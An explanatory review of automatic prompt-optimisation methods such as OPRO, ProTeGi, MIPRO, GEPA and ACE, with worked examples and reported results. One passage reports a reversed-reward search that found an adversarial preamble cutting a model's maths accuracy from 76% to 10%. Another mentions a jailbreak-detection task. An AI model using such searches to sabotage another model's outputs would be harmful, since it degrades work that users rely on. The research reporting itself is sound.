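# Automatic optimisation of prompts and written policies, and whether a cheaper model can follow guidance written by a stronger one

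## What it means to optimise an instruction against labelled examples

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its output depends on the text it is given and on its weights, the billions of numbers set by training. The text usually includes a prompt, which gives instructions for the task. Changing the prompt is easier than changing the weights, which takes a training run. People have mostly improved prompts by hand, trying a wording, reading the output and trying another. Automatic prompt optimisation uses software for this trial and error. A language model proposes new wordings and a program scores each one on examples with known answers, without changing the weights.

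Optimisation can change a prompt a great deal. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) optimised the prompts of a question-answering system without changing its model, GPT-4.1 Mini. The system searches for documents twice because its questions need facts from several places. The prompt for the second search was originally a one-line instruction to write a query from the question and a summary of an earlier result. The optimised prompt was about a page long. It explained that the first search had already used the original question, warned against paraphrasing that question, and gave an example: if the summary describes a small civil parish and the question asks for the population of the wider region, search for the region.

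Guidance here means natural-language text that steers a model's work, whether a prompt, a rule document or a longer manual. The follower is the model that applies the guidance to cases, and the writer is the model that proposes or revises it. Names for these roles vary. In *Efficient Task Adaptation in Large Language Models*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) call the follower the "task LLM" and the writer the "optimizer LLM", and note that developers often pick a strong proprietary model as the writer. One model can also do both jobs, as in *TeleTune* (2026), a method for improving the instructions of software agents. Optimisation starts from a seed prompt, such as the single line above.

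### The objective

A labelled example is a pair (x, y) of an input and the output that a person or a trusted procedure has marked as right. For forming plurals, x might be "cat" and y "cats". For detecting hate speech, x is an online comment and y an annotator's verdict on it. The follower M receives the guidance p and the input x and returns an answer, M(p, x), and a score s measures how well that answer matches y. The simplest score is 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, also tried the log probability that the follower assigns to the right answer, expecting a finer scale to help the search while all the candidates were still poor. This requires access to the follower's probabilities, which commercial services often withhold.

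The aim is to find the text with the highest expected score over the whole range of cases, T, that the follower will meet:

$$p^* = \arg\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim T}\big[\,s(M(p,x),\,y)\,\big]$$

Zhou and colleagues state the problem in this form, using different symbols. Agrawal and colleagues also limit the search to B rollouts, where a rollout is one run of the follower on one example, including scoring.

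Nobody can compute that expectation. It ranges over cases that have not arrived yet, and most cases that have arrived carry no label. A program can only compute the average over the n labelled examples it has:

$$\hat{S}_n(p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(M(p,x_i),\,y_i)$$

*SPEAR* (2026) defines the objective as such an average rather than as an expectation, with a cap on the number of evaluations and, optionally, a minimum value for a second measure.

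The average score becomes a more precise estimate of true accuracy as n, the number of examples, grows. If each answer is scored right or wrong and the prompt's true accuracy is a, the standard error of the average is √(a(1 − a)/n). At 80% accuracy, this is 5.7 percentage points for 50 examples and 3.3 points for 150. Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023) used these sample sizes in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, with 50 examples for development and 150 for testing on each task. One measurement on 50 examples cannot reliably show which of two prompts is better if their true accuracies differ by three points, although testing both on the same examples makes the comparison somewhat more precise.

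A small sample can also fit more than one rule. Honovich, Shaham and colleagues (2022), in *Instruction Induction*, give the input "The coffee is too hot" with the output "The, too, hot". The instruction could be to list the words containing the letter T or to list the words of three letters. Both score perfectly on this example but can produce different outputs for another sentence. Honovich and colleagues found that five examples were usually enough to identify the rule in their simple tasks, but expected more difficulty with something like detailed guidelines for annotators.

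### Training, validation and test sets

A search compares many prompts and keeps the one with the best average score, which tends to be partly luck. The usual protection is to split the labelled examples by purpose. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) divides 100, 200 or 300 examples equally between a training set and a validation set. The writer sees training examples that the follower got wrong and drafts revisions. Scores on the validation set determine which revision to keep, and a separate test set is then used to measure its performance.

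Strictly speaking, held-out examples are those that played no part in writing or choosing the guidance, so only the test set qualifies. The generalisation gap is the difference between the score on the examples used for optimisation and the score on new ones.

Papers use different names for the sets of examples involved. *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) has separate training, selection and test splits, but describes the selection split as held-out even though it is used to decide which edits to keep. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) has only a training set and a test set by default, so training accuracy is both shown to the writer and used to rank its proposals. Agrawal and colleagues divide their training data into one part for feedback and another for selection. Anyone comparing two reported gains needs to check how each set of examples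 was used, whatever it is called.

### Why the search is hard

Ordinary training uses gradients, which give the direction in which a small change to each weight would improve the score. The training program then adjusts all the weights at once. Text can't be changed in such small steps, because there is no word a hundredth of the way from "always" to "usually". Trying every possible text is also infeasible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of length twenty. *GRAPE* (2026), which uses prompt optimisation as a test problem for search algorithms, represents 5,014 ready-made prompts as points in a space of numbers. An algorithm may find a promising direction in that space, but it still has to use the nearest prompt that exists.

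Many developers can also reach the follower only through an interface that accepts and returns text, so they could not obtain gradients even for methods that can use them. The follower is then a black box. The program submits a prompt and observes the scores, and the follower's answers are the only evidence of why the prompt scored as it did.

Similar wordings may also produce very different results. In 2023 experiments by Yang and colleagues, Google's PaLM 2-L solved 71.8% of a set of grade-school word problems when its answer began with "Let's think step by step." and 60.5% when it began with "Let's solve the problem together." It solved only 49.4% with a sentence combining the two, "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step."

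That case is probably near the extreme. The follower was a pre-trained model that nobody had tuned to follow instructions. Its accuracy ranged from 34.0% to 71.8% across four baseline openings, one of them empty, while the accuracy of text-bison, an instruction-tuned model, ranged only from 56.8% to 65.6% across the same four. *SAGE* (2026) goes further and describes the prompt space that matters in practice as low-dimensional, smooth in meaning and dense with adequate solutions. If that is right, a decent prompt is fairly easy to find, but noisy measurements make it hard to tell a decent prompt from a very good one.

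Those measurements cost money because scoring one prompt on n examples takes n calls to the follower. Yang and colleagues scored each instruction for the word problems on 3.5% of 7,473 training examples, or about 260, and by default had the writer produce eight instructions at each of 200 steps. A full run at those settings needs up to about 400,000 follower calls. In the same experiments, an instruction from step 6 had 78.2% training accuracy and one from step 107 had 80.2%, so most of that spending can bring little improvement.

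### Neighbouring methods

Fine-tuning uses the same labelled examples to change the model's weights. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) describes prompting as a search within what the fixed model can already do, and fine-tuning as a change to what it can do. This distinction is hard to apply, because a failed search for a prompt does not prove that no prompt would have worked. According to Park and colleagues, training even a small portion of the weights gives strong and stable results but requires access to them. They note that a prompt works through a public interface and stays readable, but a long one adds computation to every call. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) adds that a prompt is reversible, and favours changing the weights where instructions do not reliably produce the behaviour.

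Optimising a prompt can sometimes work better than training a model's weights. Agrawal and colleagues compared their prompt optimiser with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that adjusts weights, on the open model Qwen3 8B. Across six tasks, the optimised prompts outperformed GRPO by 6% on average, and optimising them took up to 35 times fewer rollouts. GRPO had 24,000 rollouts per task, but Agrawal and colleagues say recent projects have used up to hundreds of thousands. The result therefore applies when rollouts are scarce and doesn't show how well GRPO would do with a longer training run. Developers can also combine the two approaches. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) cites work by Soylu and colleagues in which prompt optimisation and fine-tuning gave complementary gains.

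Soft prompts fall between the two. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, froze a model and placed a few learned vectors ahead of the input, where the vectors for ordinary words would go. For a model of 11 billion weights, a soft prompt five positions long has 20,480 numbers. At that model size, the method matched full fine-tuning on a benchmark of language understanding. But it needs gradients from inside the model, and the learned vectors do not correspond to readable words, which makes them much harder to check or correct than a verbal prompt. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Engineering*, treat both kinds of prompt as solutions to the same maximisation problem, over a continuous space for soft prompts and a discrete one for verbal prompts.

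Labelled examples can also go straight into the prompt. A model shown five informal sentences with formal versions will often produce a good formal version of a sixth without any instruction. Researchers call this in-context learning. Honovich and colleagues instead asked the model to state the rule, and it produced instructions such as "Use formal language". A prompt can easily combine instructions and examples. Pryzant and colleagues kept a fixed pair of worked examples in the prompt while optimising the rest, and optimisation often adds illustrations to the instruction itself, like the civil parish above.

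In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a model drafts a reply, criticises it and rewrites it, with no labelled training data. Only that reply improves, and the next input starts from the same prompt as before. The method helped a good deal with tasks like dialogue and code readability but hardly at all with mathematics, where three models gained between 0 and 0.2 points. ChatGPT's feedback on the mathematical answers was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. Gains rose above 5% when an external source indicated whether the current answer was wrong, which is the kind of information a label supplies.

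### From short instructions to skills and rule documents

Earlier work had used gradients to search for trigger words, and the results were often unreadable. *A Systematic Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization Techniques* (Ramnath, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) credits Honovich and colleagues with first having language models infer readable prompts from examples, in May 2022. The best model's instructions at that time led to correct outputs 43.6% of the time, against 66.4% for instructions that people wrote. In November 2022, Zhou and colleagues added search, generating many candidates and keeping the one that scored best, and matched or beat human instructions on all 24 tasks that Honovich and colleagues had used. In 2023, Pryzant and colleagues had a model write a criticism of the current prompt based on its errors and then edit the prompt to address it, while Yang and colleagues showed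 a model past instructions with their scores and asked for a better one. *Automatic Prompt Optimization via Heuristic Search* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) fits such methods into a common cycle, in which a method starts with some candidates, then evaluates, selects and updates them until it meets a stopping rule.

Researchers now apply the same cycle to longer documents, such as agent skills. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a browser or a spreadsheet, over many steps. A skill is a reusable package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the agent loads when a task needs it. In TeleTune, a skill may specify something as small as which field of a form to fill in first. *Retrieval-Augmented Skill Optimization via Cross-Harness Adaptation* (2026) sets up the problem in much the same way as above. It keeps the model and its tools fixed and varies only the skill's text, drawing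 candidate skills from training tasks and using validation tasks to choose between them. *Goldsmith* (2026) does this for a written definition that a model follows when annotating texts, and accepts or rejects each candidate based on its errors against trusted labels.

A definition of that kind is a written policy, meaning guidance on how to decide cases, for example which comments count as hate speech and how to treat quotation or irony. In reinforcement learning, a policy is instead a model's rule for choosing actions. For a language model trained by GRPO, that rule lies in the weights, which determine how likely each next word is. The two senses overlap in the literature. *SkillOpt* defines a skill as a "natural-language policy", and Agrawal and colleagues use π, the usual symbol for a policy in reinforcement learning, to stand for a prompt.

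## How a loop writes, tests and keeps new instructions

A program that improves guidance runs the follower on some labelled examples with the current version and scores the answers. It then gives the writer that version and some evidence of how the follower did, and the writer returns a new version. The program tests the new version, keeps or discards it, and repeats the cycle until its budget of rollouts runs out. Methods differ mainly in what evidence they give the writer and how many versions they keep each round.

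### Sorting eight customer messages

Suppose a shop wants to find the messages that its staff must answer the same day. The staff have labelled eight old messages, and the seed prompt is "Is this message urgent? Answer Yes or No." The table shows invented but plausible answers from a follower under the seed prompt and two later revisions.

| | Message | Staff label | Seed prompt | First revision | Second revision |
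|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | THIRD time of asking, where is my invoice??? | No | Yes (wrong) | No | No |
| 2 | Could you change the address on this morning's order? | Yes | No (wrong) | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Someone has logged in to my account and it wasn't me. | Yes | Yes | No (wrong) | Yes |
| 4 | What time do you open on Sundays? | No | No | No | No |
| 5 | This is the worst shop I have ever used! | No | Yes (wrong) | No | No |
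| 6 | I ordered the wrong size an hour ago, can I cancel? | Yes | No (wrong) | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | The box was dented but the kettle works fine. | No | No | No | No |
| 8 | You have charged my card nine times since breakfast. | Yes | Yes | No (wrong) | Yes |
| | Correct | | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The seed prompt doesn't define "urgent", and the follower judges largely by tone. It wrongly flags two angry messages that can wait and misses two urgent messages that are polite. The program shows the writer messages 1, 2 and 5 with their labels and the follower's wrong answers. The writer returns a first revision: "Answer Yes only if the customer wants to change or cancel an order that has not been sent. Ignore anger and capital letters."

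The follower now gets all three of those messages right, up from none. On the full eight, its score rises only from four to six, because the new rule corrects four answers but makes two others wrong. Those two messages, about a stranger in the account and repeated card charges, have nothing to do with unsent orders. Because the score improved, the program keeps the revision and runs another round. This time the writer sees the two new errors together with messages 2 and 6, which the follower now gets right. The writer's new instruction is: "Answer Yes if a day's delay would make the problem harder to put right, for example because an order is about to leave or the customer's money or account is at risk. Ignore anger and capital letters."

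The second revision gets all eight messages right, but the writer has already seen six of them, so only new messages can test whether the rule works more generally.

### Earlier ways of proposing text

The writer in that example read individual errors. In APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer), a method by Zhou and colleagues, the writer instead gets a few inputs with their correct outputs and has to infer an instruction that could have produced those outputs. In the shop's case, it would read the labelled messages and guess the staff's rule. The program scores many such guesses on a small subset of the training data, drops the weak ones and tests the rest on fresh examples, so that most of the computation goes to promising candidates.

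The chosen instructions had an interquartile mean score of 0.810 across 24 language tasks (the average without the highest and lowest quarters of scores), against 0.749 for instructions written by people. Zhou and colleagues also tried a loop in which the writer produced variations on the best candidates and the program scored them. The candidates generally improved, but the top one tended to stay the same. APE leaves this loop out by default, so it is closer to sampling one large batch of candidates and choosing the best than to a cycle of improvement.

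Yang and colleagues' method, OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting), relies mainly on the history of the search. The writer sees the 20 best instructions so far with their training scores, plus three examples of the task, and has to write an instruction that scores higher. OPRO lists the instructions from worst to best, which gave better results than the reverse or a random order, possibly because models tend to imitate whatever is near the end of their prompt.

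The best-known opening OPRO found is "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." PaLM 2-L solved 80.2% of the grade-school word problems with it, 8.4 points more than with the best baseline opening. A different writer found "Break this down.", which scored 79.9%. The two lines have little in common, and the scores don't show why either worked. In the shop's case, an OPRO writer would learn that one prompt scored 50 and another 75, but not that the better one had failed on a stolen account.

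ProTeGi, a method by Pryzant and colleagues, sends the writer two fixed requests. In the first, the writer receives the current prompt with a group of four errors and is asked for reasons why the prompt could have led to them. In the second, it receives one of those reasons and is asked for an improved prompt. Pryzant and colleagues call the reasons "gradients" by analogy with numerical gradients, though the method doesn't calculate any. The program also has the writer paraphrase each edited prompt. It then samples eight successors for each parent and carries the best four prompts into the next round, which is known as beam search.

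Choosing those four takes many follower calls, and ProTeGi economises by treating the choice as a bandit problem, named after slot machines with unknown payouts. One of the rules it uses gives the next test to the prompt p with the highest value of

$$Q(p) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(p)}}$$

Here Q(p) is the prompt's estimated score so far, N(p) is the number of tests it has had, t counts the rounds of testing and c sets how much to favour prompts with few tests. A prompt that did badly on two examples is therefore more likely to be tested again than one that did badly on forty. One task was to detect jailbreaks, or attempts to make a model break its own rules. With an average of 50 tests per prompt, using this formula led to an F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) of 0.85, compared with 0.77 when the program spread its tests evenly.

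ProTeGi improved on the starting prompts by 15.3% on average over four classification tasks, and on APE-style sampling by 3.9%. Performance peaked after about three rounds on every task. Some of its edits show why a program has to test what the writer produces. In the starting prompt for fake news, Yes meant that a statement was a lie and No meant that it was not. In one rewrite, Yes meant true and No meant false, so a follower that obeyed it perfectly would get every label backwards. In another case, the writer responded to a message asking for common child grooming techniques, which the annotators had labelled as a jailbreak, by replacing the jailbreak prompt with one for detecting messages about child grooming.

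### Systems with several prompts

Many applications, like the question-answering system that searches twice, call a model more than once per case. The label shows whether the final answer was right, but not which prompt caused an error. In *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024) call this the credit assignment problem. Their optimiser, MIPRO, handles it by writing prompts and choosing among them in separate steps.

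MIPRO first runs the system on training inputs and saves the intermediate steps of the runs that scored well. Those steps can serve as worked examples for each prompt, even though nobody labelled them. The writer then drafts all the instructions to be tested, several for each prompt, using a summary of the data and a description of the system. A statistical model learns which combinations of instructions and worked examples tend to score well. It picks the next combination to try and updates itself from the result on a small random batch. From time to time, MIPRO scores the best combination so far on the full training set.

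The statistical model is needed because the number of combinations grows quickly. With 18 instructions and 18 sets of examples, one prompt has 324 possible combinations and a pair of prompts has about 105,000. MIPRO beat the baseline optimisers on five of seven tasks with the small open model Llama 3 8B, by up to 13% in accuracy. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues acknowledge that its weakness is the fixed set of proposals. If none of the 18 instructions mentions unsent orders, testing will not add that point. A later version, MIPROv2, became a standard tool and was the main rival of the optimiser that Agrawal and colleagues published in 2025.

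### GEPA

That optimiser is GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto. It keeps a pool of candidates, each a full set of prompts for the system, and makes new candidates from existing ones. It first divides the labelled data into feedback examples, which the writer may read, and selection examples, which are used only for scoring. The pool starts with only the seed prompts, which the program scores on every selection example. Each round then goes as follows.

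1. The program picks a parent from the pool and one of the parent's prompts to revise, taking the prompts in turn.
2. It runs the parent on a minibatch of three feedback examples and records the full traces: the reasoning, the tool calls and the outputs at every stage.
3. The writer reads the current prompt with the traces, the scores and any written feedback, and returns a new prompt.
4. The program runs the changed system on the same three examples. If the average score has not risen, it discards the change.
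5. If the score has risen, the program runs the new candidate on all the selection examples and adds it to the pool.

When the rollouts run out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average on the selection examples.

In step 3, the reflection, GEPA uses more than right and wrong answers. Many scoring programs produce useful text before they reduce it to a number, such as a compiler's report of the line where the code failed. For the document-search tasks, Agrawal and colleagues had the scorer list the relevant documents that the system had not yet found. For an instruction-following task, it listed which constraints the answer had met and missed. The standing request to the writer is to put "niche and domain specific factual information" into the new prompt, because the follower may not have it later. GEPA would have less to work with if the shop's staff gave only a Yes or No, although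 it can also use written explanations of the labels where people have supplied them.

The minibatch test in step 4 is meant to save money. Running parent and child on three examples takes six rollouts, while adding a child to the pool takes one rollout per selection example, and three of the six tasks had 300 selection examples. With 300 selection examples, a GPT-4.1 Mini or Qwen3 8B search of about 6,900 rollouts could fully score at most 22 candidates, including the seed. Agrawal and colleagues report that selection used most of the budget, and that GEPA needed only 79 to 737 rollouts on feedback examples to reach its best prompts.

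### Choosing a parent by example

A search that always revises the candidate with the best average score can get stuck. In one run that Agrawal and colleagues show, such a search found a single improvement, then used the rest of its budget without improving on it. GEPA instead compares candidates example by example.

For example, the loop might test three prompts for the shop, A, B and C, on four selection messages, scoring each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

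| Prompt | Message 1 | Message 2 | Message 3 | Message 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |

For each message, GEPA lists the prompts with the top score. Those are A and C for messages 1 and 2, B and C for message 3, and B alone for message 4. GEPA then removes any prompt that another dominates, meaning the other does at least as well on every message and better on at least one. C dominates A, so A drops out. C doesn't dominate B, because C gets message 4 wrong.

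GEPA draws the parent at random from those that remain, with a probability proportional to f, the number of messages on which a prompt has the top score:

$$P(k) = \frac{f(k)}{\sum_j f(j)}$$

C leads on three messages and B on two, so C is chosen with probability 3/5 and B with probability 2/5. A has no chance of being chosen, even though its average is the same as B's. Only B solves the fourth message, so its wording may contain something worth building on. The set of undominated candidates is called a Pareto front, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, and gives GEPA the second half of its name.

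Agrawal and colleagues compared this rule with two alternatives on four tasks with Qwen3 8B, leaving the rest of the loop unchanged. The average score rose over the seed prompts by 12.4 points with selection by example, 6.1 points when the program always took the best candidate, and 5.1 points with a beam of four. About half of GEPA's gain on those tasks therefore depended on how it chose parents, which is separate from how well the writer reflects.

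### GEPA's results

The main experiments covered six tasks. HotpotQA asks questions whose answers are spread over several documents, and HoVer requires a system to find all the documents needed to check a claim. IFBench tests constraints such as using a word at least three times. In PUPA a trusted model has to get help from an outside one without passing on personal details. AIME-2025 and LiveBench-Math consist of mathematics problems. Agrawal and colleagues ran GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method, only on Qwen3 8B, for which the test scores were:

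| Task | Seed prompts | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

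GEPA beat GRPO on five tasks, by margins from 0.7 points on LiveBench-Math to 19 on HotpotQA, and lost by 6 points on AIME-2025. The figure of up to 35 times fewer rollouts comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts and GRPO used a fixed 24,000. GEPA's search continued to 3,593 rollouts because there was no way to know then that it wouldn't find a better prompt. Over full runs, GEPA used 3 to 13 times fewer rollouts than GRPO. A fairer comparison still strongly favours GEPA, which reached GRPO's best validation score after 243 to 1,179 rollouts, depending on the task.

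GEPA's lead over MIPROv2, averaged over all six tasks, is 7.0 percentage points with Qwen3 8B and 6.6 with GPT-4.1 Mini, where GEPA scored 65.2, MIPROv2 58.7 and the seed prompts 53.0. The abstract of the conference version by Agrawal and colleagues gives the lead as more than 10 points, with 12 on AIME-2025 as the example, but only individual tasks show a lead that large. AIME-2025 has just 30 problems, which the follower attempted five times each, so 12 points amounts to between three and four problems. The comparison was otherwise fair, as GEPA's budget on each task was within about 10% of what MIPROv2 had used.

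GEPA can merge two candidates that share an ancestor but differ in which prompts have been revised, taking the better version of each prompt. Merging raised the average score by about a point with GPT-4.1 Mini but lowered it by more than two points with Qwen3 8B. On IFBench, the merged Qwen3 8B system fell to 28.2, well below the seed's score. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the drop to when the merges took place, since they had used the same settings for both models.

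The loop will also make instructions worse if the score rewards failure. In a separate test, Agrawal and colleagues reversed the reward, so that GEPA searched for a preamble that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at AIME problems while leaving the task intact. The best-scoring preamble mixed the formatting instructions with trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its replies with the literal placeholder from the instructions instead of an answer.

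### The three-example test

A minibatch of three is a very rough test of a rewrite. If parent and child are each right half the time, and their answers vary independently, the child will still outscore its parent on three examples about 34% of the time. A rewrite can also pass if it fixes those three cases but makes others worse, as the shop's first revision did with the stolen account.

Chen, Wang and Chen (2026), in *AdaGEPA*, measured how often this happens. They collected 458 rewrites that had passed the three-example test in runs of GEPA and several variants. On the full selection set, 233 of them beat their parents, 54 tied and 171 did worse. Gains on the three examples were almost unrelated to gains on the full set, with a correlation of 0.08. Because only about half of the rewrites that pass the test are real improvements, GEPA relies on the full scoring, which takes more model calls,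 to separate the good rewrites from the bad.

AdaGEPA addresses this by choosing the feedback more carefully. Before each reflection, it looks up where the parent has been scoring badly and swaps at most one of the three examples for one that bears on that weakness. Replacing all three worked less well, because early candidates improved but the search then stalled. On a task of tracking what a customer wants during a conversation, AdaGEPA finished 2.5 points ahead of ordinary GEPA over five paired runs. In a replication with ten runs, it was 1.6 points ahead at half the budget and level at the end. The method therefore seems to find good prompts sooner, which helps when rollouts are scarce, but it may not find better ones.

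A loop can also save rollouts by being more selective about which candidates it scores in full. The method in *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) revises several parents on several minibatches at once, then scores fewer of the results in full, 20 compared with GEPA's 30. Together, its variants had the best result in seven of ten combinations of model and dataset. That count slightly overstates the method's advantage, because several variants competed with one configuration of GEPA.

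### Showing the writer what already works

The shop's first revision broke two answers because the writer's input contained only failures, and nothing in it indicated that a stolen account already counted as urgent. Koh, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Reflection for Iterative Prompt Optimization*, built a loop at LinkedIn to address this problem. Their program groups similar cases by fitting a small decision tree to the follower's results, using features such as the length of the answer or whether the correct answer appears in the retrieved text. It picks a group with many errors and shows the writer some of those errors next to successes from the same group. It keeps the resulting edit only if the score on a validation set goes up. It can also apply a regression gate, which rejects an edit that breaks too many protected cases.

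The experiment tested one edit of each kind on a HotpotQA system with GPT-4.1 Mini as the follower, using 500 validation and 500 test questions. The starting prompt scored 51.4% on the test set.

| Evidence shown to the writer | Test score | Errors fixed | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures and successes from one branch | 60.4% | 54 | 9 |
| Failures and successes picked at random | 59.0% | 52 | 14 |
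| Failures only, from one branch | 54.6% | 35 | 19 |

Including successes made much more difference than the tree did, and Koh and colleagues say that the 1.4-point gap between the top two rows is well within the noise. On the same data, light versions of MIPROv2 and GEPA reached 59.4% and 57.0%. In the next round, the program rejected a second edit, meant to stop the follower from leaving out qualifiers, because it fixed 7 validation answers but broke 36.

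The case for contrast is still weaker than the table suggests. Each row reports a single edit, and a second attempt with the same evidence might have produced a better or worse one. Zhou and Cheng (2026) compared nine choices of evidence on five datasets in *What Should the Reflector See?*. They used Qwen3.5-9B as both writer and follower, with a search modelled on GEPA's. Showing only failures gave the largest average gain, 8.0 points, just ahead of a balanced mix of failures and successes at 7.5. On LiveBench-Math, the failures-only prompt led to wrong answers on 7.5% of the questions that had been answered correctly before, compared with 25% for the balanced mix, which is the reverse of the LinkedIn pattern. On HotpotQA, neither choice produced a better prompt than the seed.

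These results also come from one search per dataset and strategy, and the failures-only strategy's lead comes largely from LiveBench-Math, where the score rose from 34.0% to 67.7%. On graduate-level science questions, failures-only lost 3.1 points. The successes that Zhou and Cheng used came from a random batch rather than being chosen for their similarity to the errors. The best kind of evidence probably depends on the task, so it makes sense for someone building a loop to try more than one kind and to count the answers a change breaks as well as those it fixes.

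The winning edit for LinkedIn told the follower to return only the exact short answer found in the text, with no explanation. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps on Locally Served Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar gain from GEPA, which raised a DeepSeek model from 85.2% to 90.8% on a set of mathematics problems. The evolved prompt told the model to give only the final answer in a box, use exact values instead of decimals, and put multiple-choice answers in the expected form. These rules turned near matches into exact ones and cut the average output from 1,104 tokens (word pieces) to 727. Such improvements are useful wherever a program has to read the answers, but they don't make the follower better at mathematics, and they don't show how much the writer's reflection contributes.

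### Adding notes instead of rewriting

GEPA has the writer produce a whole new prompt each time. Its prompts stay fairly compact, up to 9.2 times shorter than those of MIPROv2, which include worked examples. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that short prompts are a disadvantage when a task depends on many small facts, and that repeated rewriting can lose what earlier rounds have gathered. In their clearest example, a model kept notes for an agent that operates everyday apps such as email. After 60 steps the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model rewrote them as a 122-token summary, and accuracy dropped to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without notes.

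Their own system, ACE, stores guidance as a list of separate items, each holding one strategy, fact or common mistake. Every item has an identifier and two counters for how often the follower marked it as helpful or harmful. After each example, one call to a model extracts lessons from it, and another turns the lessons into new or amended items. Ordinary code then merges these into the list and removes near-duplicates, so ACE never rewrites the document as a whole. For the shop, ACE would add an item about strangers in an account after message 3 and leave the one about unsent orders unchanged.

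ACE also skips the step in which GEPA scores each new version before accepting it, so it needs far fewer rollouts (357 on the app tasks, against 1,434 for GEPA). The average score on those tasks rose from 42.4 to 59.4 with ACE, which used DeepSeek-V3.1 in every role, and to 46.4 with GEPA. Most of ACE's gain came from accumulating items, since a version without the separate call for extracting lessons and with only one pass through the examples still reached 55.1. On two financial tasks, ACE averaged 81.9 and GEPA 72.5, from a baseline of 69.1. Zhang and colleagues accept that long notes don't suit every task, and say a short general instruction often works better on HotpotQA. A follow-up, *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026), lets the length of the notes vary from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens depending on the task, and reports higher training accuracy than ACE with 4.8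 times fewer rollouts.

ACE doesn't test each change before making it, so it depends heavily on the quality of its feedback. In the app tasks it did nearly as well without labels, scoring 57.2, because seeing whether the agent's code ran or failed was informative enough. Financial tagging, where the follower assigns items in company reports to one of 139 categories, offers no such signal. There ACE raised accuracy from 70.7% to 76.7% when it updated its notes from labelled cases as they arrived. Without the labels, accuracy fell to 67.3%.

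## Whether the loop learns from the labelled examples

A score can rise during optimisation for two reasons. The inference explanation is that the writer works out the task's rule from the labels and the follower's errors, as it did when it read the shop's messages and wrote a rule about unsent orders. Agrawal and colleagues describe GEPA this way, as learning high-level rules from trial and error. The selection explanation is that the writer can already produce plausible rewrites from its own training, whatever the examples contain, and the program keeps one that happens to score well.

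Both explanations require labels, but the writer has to read them only for inference, since selection uses them just for scoring. An experiment can therefore tell the two explanations apart by changing what the writer sees.

| Change to the loop | Prediction if the writer infers the rule | Prediction if the score selects a good guess |
|---|---|---|
| The writer reads wrong labels | It learns a wrong rule and true accuracy falls | Little changes, as long as the program selects with correct labels |
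| The writer sees no examples | Most of the gain disappears | Most of the gain remains |
| Training goes on for many rounds | The training score keeps climbing as the writer fixes more errors | The training score rises early, then levels off as better guesses become rarer |

### Wrong labels, missing labels and long runs

Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested all three changes on loops like ProTeGi, in which a model's criticism serves as the gradient. Claude 3.7 Sonnet both wrote and followed the prompts. The tasks were graduate-level science questions (GPQA), puzzles about who is lying (Web of Lies) and arithmetic with invented operators, each with 30 training examples. A standard run went through those examples once, three at a time. In some configurations, with 30 trials each, every new prompt replaced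 the last one. In others, with five trials each, the program wrote three versions at every step and kept the best only if it beat the current prompt on 50 validation questions.

In the wrong-label runs, the program showed the writer the option after the correct one in GPQA, a random answer in Web of Lies, and the correct number plus a random integer between −10 and 10 in arithmetic. Accuracy was not significantly lower than with correct labels in any of the 12 comparisons. The comparisons without validation provide some evidence against a large effect, since they had a 79% chance of detecting one. Those with validation had only a 12% chance, so they provide almost no evidence.

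Hiding the correct answers did significant harm only on Web of Lies, and only without validation. A wrong label can be better than none because it still shows the writer what kind of answer the task expects. Melcer and colleagues think the loop mostly helps with format and general advice, such as reasoning step by step or keeping answers under the length limit. They also asked the writer to improve the prompt without any data, which raised accuracy on GPQA and arithmetic, so a writer's general knowledge can evidently improve a prompt even when nothing selects between versions. The loop with feedback still did better than the data-free one on arithmetic and, without validation, on Web of Lies, so the examples also helped.

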